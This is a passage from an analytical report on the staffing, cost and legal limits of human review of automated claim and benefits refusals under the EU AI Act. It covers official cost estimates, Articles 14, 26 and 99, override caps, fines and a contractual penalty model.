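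An organisation can protect review time by capping the number of files per reviewer and deciding in advance how to handle any excess. It can hire staff, let the queue grow, or pay the claims it has no time to check. A growing queue leaves patients waiting for money they may be owed. Hiring enough reviewers for 1,000 more refusals would cost the insurer about €6,700 a month. If an outdated model is producing most of the extra refusals, replacing it may be cheaper.

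Protected time helps only if reviewers use it. A screen that blocks the "confirm" button for ten minutes keeps the file open, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. The test with planted errors should also cover five and seven minutes, in case most of the benefit comes before ten minutes.

Reviewers also need to be able to override decisions without a throughput metric harming their careers, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes among its principles for oversight. Such harm can occur even if nobody threatens them. With ten minutes per file, the insurer's reviewers make 98 overrides a month, of which 60 are right and 38 are wrong. If each override takes another 15 minutes of paperwork, that adds 24.5 hours a month, which a department that counts only closed files will treat as lost output.

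Counting override work as part of the job would cost the insurer €980 a month. If reviewers then caught only ten more wrong refusals a month, the cost would be €98 each, less than half of what the insurer pays for each error caught in the last eight minutes of the check. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the evidence comes mainly from cases such as naviHealth, where staff described being disciplined for departing from a prediction.

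Making overrides easy could also make reviewers too generous. If they overturned 5% of correct refusals instead of 2%, the insurer would make 57 more wrong payments, worth €22,800, while catching ten errors would prevent only €8,000 of harm. Experienced handlers should therefore recheck a sample of overrides as well as confirmations.

### What the official cost estimates leave out

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act count AI systems, whereas most of the cost of review depends on the number of decisions. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment*, which the European Commission used for its own figures, puts the annual cost of human oversight at €7,764 per system:

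| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a data scientist's working time | €6,400 |
| Additional software | €500 |
| 27 hours of other staff time, including training | €864 |

A data scientist who works on the system for half a day a week could monitor the refusal rate and investigate sudden changes, but could not read 2,000 doctor's letters a month. If a public health fund, whose claims software may well be high-risk, had the insurer's caseload, spending ten minutes reviewing each refusal would cost €160,000 a year, about 20 times the estimate. Spending two minutes on each would still cost €32,000 a year.

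The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges how uncertain its figure is. It says the cost depends on which forms of oversight count as meaningful. The forms it lists range from a stop button to a rule that only a person may reject an application for social security benefits, but its estimate assumes the same staffing for all of them. The hourly rate of €32 may also be too low, since most experts at a workshop on the estimates thought it did not reflect what AI specialists earn.

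The study estimates that meeting all five sets of requirements it examined would cost €29,277 per system, or about 17% of the price of a typical €170,000 system. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* puts businesses' direct costs at €6,000 to €7,000 once per application and €5,000 to €8,000 a year after that, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Commission attributed the annual cost to the time deployers spend on human oversight. Its EU-wide estimate of €100 million to €500 million in 2025 excludes this annual cost because deployers, rather than suppliers, bear it.

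The public argument over these figures was about other costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's study, replied that the Center seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main costs arise only for high-risk systems. It also objected that the Center had not accounted for what companies already do without the law.

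The two sides also disagreed about quality-management systems, the internal procedures a provider needs to show that it develops its products properly. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Center's analyst, Ben Mueller, included the cost of setting one up, which Commission staff called "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have one. The study's estimate for a company starting from nothing is €80,000 to €160,000, so including this cost matters a lot for a small provider but little for a benefits office that buys its software and has to pay caseworkers to check it.

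The study also allows little time for testing whether oversight works. It assumes that when an outside body has to certify a system, testing human oversight takes four hours and testing robustness and accuracy takes 15. At ten minutes a file, a reviewer could get through 24 files in four hours. If one in ten contained a planted error, the test would include two or three errors, too few to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

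Some of the missing staff time is not a cost of the Act. A careful organisation would review refusals anyway, and one that used to decide every claim by hand already pays for far more staff time. But a deployer that budgets €7,764 for oversight and promises its board a 90% saving will have set aside no money for reading the files. In 2025, the Commission still had no reliable calculation of businesses' compliance costs, because most of the Act's rules did not yet apply.

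## How far the law lets cost limit oversight

A benefits agency that shortens human review to save money can make a respectable argument that the AI Act allows it:

1. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures only to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.
2. Article 14(4) requires the provider to give overseers the five listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".
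3. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.
4. The agency's budget may therefore determine how much review it carries out.

No court has settled whether the conclusion follows, because neither article applies to benefits software before 2 December 2027.

### Whether "commensurate" includes cost

Article 14(3), in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, ties the level of oversight to risk, autonomy and context, but not to cost. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A wrong refusal of housing support is just as likely and just as severe whether a caseworker costs €20 an hour or €60. The reference to autonomy weakens the agency's argument for less oversight, because software that decides more cases alone needs more.

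The agency could argue more plausibly that its small staff is part of the context of use. But a shortage of caseworkers makes mistakes harder to catch, so it is a reason for stronger safeguards. If it justified weaker ones, an agency could reduce its legal duty by dismissing caseworkers.

EU legislators have mentioned cost where they wanted it considered, but Article 14 does not mention it. Article 32 of the GDPR, on data security, lists "the costs of implementation" among the factors that determine what an organisation must do. Under Article 99 of the AI Act itself, member states must consider the economic viability of smaller companies when they impose penalties.

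The agency can still save money where the risk is low. It can spend less than ten minutes on an application for a €30 bus pass if a mistake is easy to correct. The small potential harm, not the saving, justifies the shorter review.

### What "proportionate" can and cannot reduce

The word "proportionate" gives the agency a better argument. In EU law, a proportionate measure does not go beyond what is necessary to achieve its aim, and courts often consider the burden it imposes. A court could well find that two hours of review for every bus pass is disproportionate.

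However, "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies what the *provider* must enable overseers to do. It does not address how much time the deployer must give them. Paragraph 4 also lists the five abilities "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", and paragraph 1 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. It would be odd if a qualification in paragraph 4 allowed ineffective oversight. Proportionality might let caseworkers check only a sample of small grants, but it is hard to see how it could justify checks too short to reveal any mistakes.

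The word "effectively" therefore sets a minimum standard for oversight, although the Act does not define that standard. Baum and Laux read the word as requiring more than a person's presence. The agency could reply that Article 14(1) concerns only the provider's design, in which case the dispute would be about the deployer's own duties in Article 26.

### The freedom to organise resources

Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support". Article 26(3) adds that this duty is without prejudice to "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities". The agency can argue that "without prejudice" leaves this freedom intact, so the budget takes priority when it conflicts with the support caseworkers need.

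The rest of the sentence weakens this argument, because the freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom lets the agency choose between employees and contractors, or between one central team and ten local ones. An agency with too few caseworkers to carry out the measures is not using its resources for that purpose. The duty to provide necessary support would also have almost no effect if any deployer could avoid it by citing its budget.

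Much therefore depends on the instructions for use. If they require caseworkers to read the whole file before confirming a refusal, and this takes 10 minutes, the agency has to give them that time or use the software for fewer cases. It can hardly call this unaffordable if caseworkers used to spend 12 minutes deciding each file without the software.

An agency with vague instructions is in a stronger position to defend a short review. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act clearly requires deployers to set up complex oversight mechanisms. They interpret the monitoring duty as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk arises. On this reading, the main legal limit on a short review would be the undefined word "necessary".

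The agency's strongest argument is that the legislators deliberately set no minimum review time and left the amount to the organisation that knows its caseload. On this view, courts should step in only when oversight is plainly a sham. The strongest opposing argument is that Article 14 exists to protect fundamental rights, and that "necessary" refers to what the task needs, regardless of the budget.

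The text fits the opposing case better. An agency can consider cost only when choosing between arrangements that work. It is unclear how well an arrangement has to work, though the Commission's promised guidelines could make this clearer. Article 96 requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of smaller companies and local public authorities, so the guidelines might be more lenient towards a small town's benefits office than towards a national agency.

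### The staffing rule for platform work

EU legislators wrote an explicit staffing duty into the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organise work such as food delivery through apps. The table compares Article 10 of the directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) with Article 26 of the AI Act.

| Subject | AI Act, Article 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
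| Staffing | "Necessary support" for overseers | "Sufficient human resources" for effective oversight |
| Authority | Necessary authority, not defined | Authority that expressly includes overriding decisions |
| Reprisals | No rule | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| Evaluation | Monitoring based on the instructions for use | Evaluation at least every two years, involving workers' representatives |

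The AI Act dates from June 2024 and the directive from October 2024. The benefits agency could argue that because legislators required sufficient staff in the directive but not in the AI Act, they must have meant the Act to leave staffing to deployers.

That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The directive is a labour law for one sector, while Article 26 has to cover exam scoring, border control and credit checks, so its wording would naturally be more general. The directive also treats sufficient staff as a means to "effective oversight", and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee systems effectively. If a platform needs enough staff to do this, a benefits agency presumably does too.

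The AI Act's silence matters more for reprisals than for time, because "necessary support" can fairly easily be read to include time but is hard to read as a ban on dismissal. A caseworker punished for overriding the software could still argue that they never had real authority. Article 2(11) also allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI, so a union could negotiate a clause protecting caseworkers who override the software.

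There is little experience yet of what "sufficient" means. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, listed only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the required laws by 1 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four member states missed the 2 December deadline. Data protection authorities will enforce the oversight rules, and a recital on EUR-Lex allows fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

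### Three targets at a benefits agency

Suppose a national agency receives 20,000 applications for housing support a month. Its software proposes to grant 16,000 and refuse 4,000, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. To save money, the agency's director sets three targets. The software must complete 80% of cases with no human step, caseworkers may spend at most two minutes on each review, and they may override no more than 2% of the refusals they review.

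The agency can meet a target of 80% of decisions with no human step by issuing all 16,000 grants automatically and having caseworkers review every refusal. Baum and Laux hold that Article 14 oversight does not require a person in every decision, so this is defensible if somebody also monitors the grants, for instance by sampling them for amounts that are too low. The target becomes a problem if refusals rise to 5,000, because caseworkers could then review only 4,000, and 1,000 people would receive refusals that nobody had read. This would probably also breach the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorised it.

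Whether a target of two minutes per review is lawful depends on what caseworkers can find in that time. If the screen shows each payment next to the payslip it came from, two minutes may be enough to notice back pay that the software has counted as regular income. If the evidence is on page nine of a scanned file, it probably isn't. An average of two minutes is easier to defend than a maximum, because caseworkers can save time on clear files and spend it on doubtful ones. To support its choice, the agency would need to test whether caseworkers catch planted errors within the target. It would struggle to defend the target if the instructions for use required a full reading that takes ten minutes.

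The 2% cap on overrides is the hardest target to defend. It allows 80 overrides a month when 200 refusals are wrong, so at least 120 wrong refusals must stand even if caseworkers find every mistake. Under Article 14(4)(d), overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and Article 26 requires the deployer to give them the necessary authority. A caseworker who reaches the limit on the 20th has no authority to override for the rest of the month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists role clarity among its principles for oversight, meaning that overseers know they may override, but the cap mostly forbids them to.

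The agency could not defend the cap as a way of organising its resources either. A time limit saves caseworkers' wages, whereas the cap saves money mainly by leaving people without benefits they are entitled to. If the director worries that caseworkers are too generous, a 2% threshold that triggers a recheck by a colleague would be much easier to justify, as long as the overrides stand unless the colleague finds a mistake.

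### Who inspects, and what records can prove

National market surveillance authorities will enforce these rules under penalty systems that each member state sets up, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*. Deployers have to cooperate with these authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules for the EU's own institutions.

An authority can easily check that the agency assigned and trained its overseers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* calls such procedures a poor proxy for what overseers can do. Logs are more informative because they may show how long each file was open and how often caseworkers disagreed with the software.

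Even accurate logs may not prove that oversight was nominal. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish a legal fact only if it contains the information that fact depends on. A bare log can show that a caseworker confirmed a refusal after 20 seconds, but not whether the caseworker was allowed to overrule the software or could have taken ten minutes. Making the log tamper-proof would not add this information. Janssen's claim is persuasive for simple logs, but the experiment designed to test it, in which three expert panels each see a different kind of record, has no results yet.

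The missing information is often in management documents. To show that the two-minute limit or the cap on overrides made oversight nominal, an inspector could compare the logs with:

- the written targets, caseworkers' performance reviews and any disciplinary records
- the instructions for use and the agency's fundamental-rights impact assessment
- the results of appeals and of tests with planted errors

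An email from the director setting a 2% target would be stronger evidence than thousands of time stamps, because it would show that caseworkers were not free to disagree. The inspector would have to act fairly quickly, since the deployer may be able to delete its logs after six months.

### Fines and the yearly saving

Under Article 99, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to a provider that breaches its own obligations. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the *lower* of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. Giving an authority misleading information, such as describing a two-minute check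 as a full review, can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

These fines fall on the organisation, not the individual caseworker. Otherwise, the caseworker might become what Nannini and colleagues, citing Fink, call a "liability sponge", a concept much like Elish's "moral crumple zone".

Suppose the agency cuts the review of its 4,000 monthly refusals from ten minutes each to two. It saves 533 hours a month, or about €256,000 a year at €40 an hour. If the chance of a fine is 5% a year, the fine would have to be about €5.1 million for its expected cost to match the saving. A €1 million fine has an expected cost of €50,000 a year. The maximum fine of €15 million has an expected cost of €750,000 a year, but an authority would probably reserve it for much worse cases.

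Article 99 lets authorities take into account the financial benefit an organisation gained from a breach. But a fine equal to one year's saving would deter the agency only if the fine were certain. If the agency had a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be 20 times the yearly saving. Authorities must also consider how many people were harmed, how badly, and whether the breach was intentional, which could all raise the fine.

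A public agency may face no fine, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The agency would then have more reason to worry about the duty to suspend risky software, since suspension would eliminate all the savings from automation.

The rules on fines also affect whether an agency tests how well its caseworkers catch errors. If a test shows that they find one planted error in ten and the agency changes nothing, the result is evidence against it. But under Article 99, authorities setting a fine also consider what an organisation did to limit the harm, whether it reported the breach itself, and how well it cooperated. An agency that tests its caseworkers and acts on the results is therefore safer than one that avoids testing, if authorities apply these factors consistently.

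### A model of contractual penalties

Contracts could deter poor oversight where fines do not. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models this for firms that sell expert work produced with AI, such as audits and legal advice. The "penalty" in the model is a sum the seller promises to pay if the work fails, not a fine under the AI Act.

The same idea applies to a contractor that reviews refusals for the benefits agency, which cannot see how careful the contractor's reviewers are. Suppose each missed error does the agency €800 of harm, and the agency can prove only half of them. If the contractor promises €800 for each proven error, it pays an average of €400 for each one it misses. To cover the agency's losses, it would have to promise €1,600. A contractor with careful reviewers could afford this promise more easily than one with careless reviewers, so offering it would also signal that its reviewers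 are careful.

In the model, the promise must be at least 1 / [*p* × (1 − *s*)] times the loss. Here *p* is the basic chance of proving an error, and *s* measures how far the AI that produces the work and the AI that checks it make the same mistakes. If *p* is 50% and *s* is zero, the promise must be at least twice the loss. If *s* rises to 0.4 because both AIs use the same underlying model, the promise must be at least about 3.3 times the loss.

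A court may refuse to enforce a promise of more than the actual loss. Since a UK Supreme Court judgment in 2015, the English test has been whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that would receive it. The model assumes that courts could accept the maintenance of competent human reviewers as such an interest, but only in cases where the expected penalty is large enough to distinguish good sellers from bad ones. What courts enforce then depends on what people expect them to enforce:

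*m*(next) = 1 + λ × *F*(*m*)

In this formula, *m* is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough. λ is the extra amount that courts allow when they recognise the interest, which the model sets at 3 for England. If people expect a multiple of 2.5, courts enforce 3.3 on average, and expectations rise to 4. If they expect 1.6, courts enforce about 1.2, and expectations fall to 1, which is ordinary compensation. The tipping point between these outcomes is 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, sellers may be unable to back large promises, and expectations can fall below the tipping point. Restoring the cover does not by itself reverse that fall.

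The model's main weakness is its legal assumptions. The paper acknowledges that no decided case supports the central assumption, that courts would treat reviewers' competence as a protected interest. Its numbers are calibrated rather than estimated from contract data, and the English multiple of four comes from litigation over a default interest rate. A proof checker has verified part of the mathematics, but it can't test assumptions about how judges will behave. The paper's only author discloses running a compliance consultancy.

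Companies may be able to avoid the problem by drafting the payment as, for example, a price adjustment, which English courts do not review as a penalty. The benefits agency could pay its contractor a low basic fee plus a bonus for each planted error that reviewers find. The agency would then not have to prove which real errors the reviewers had missed.
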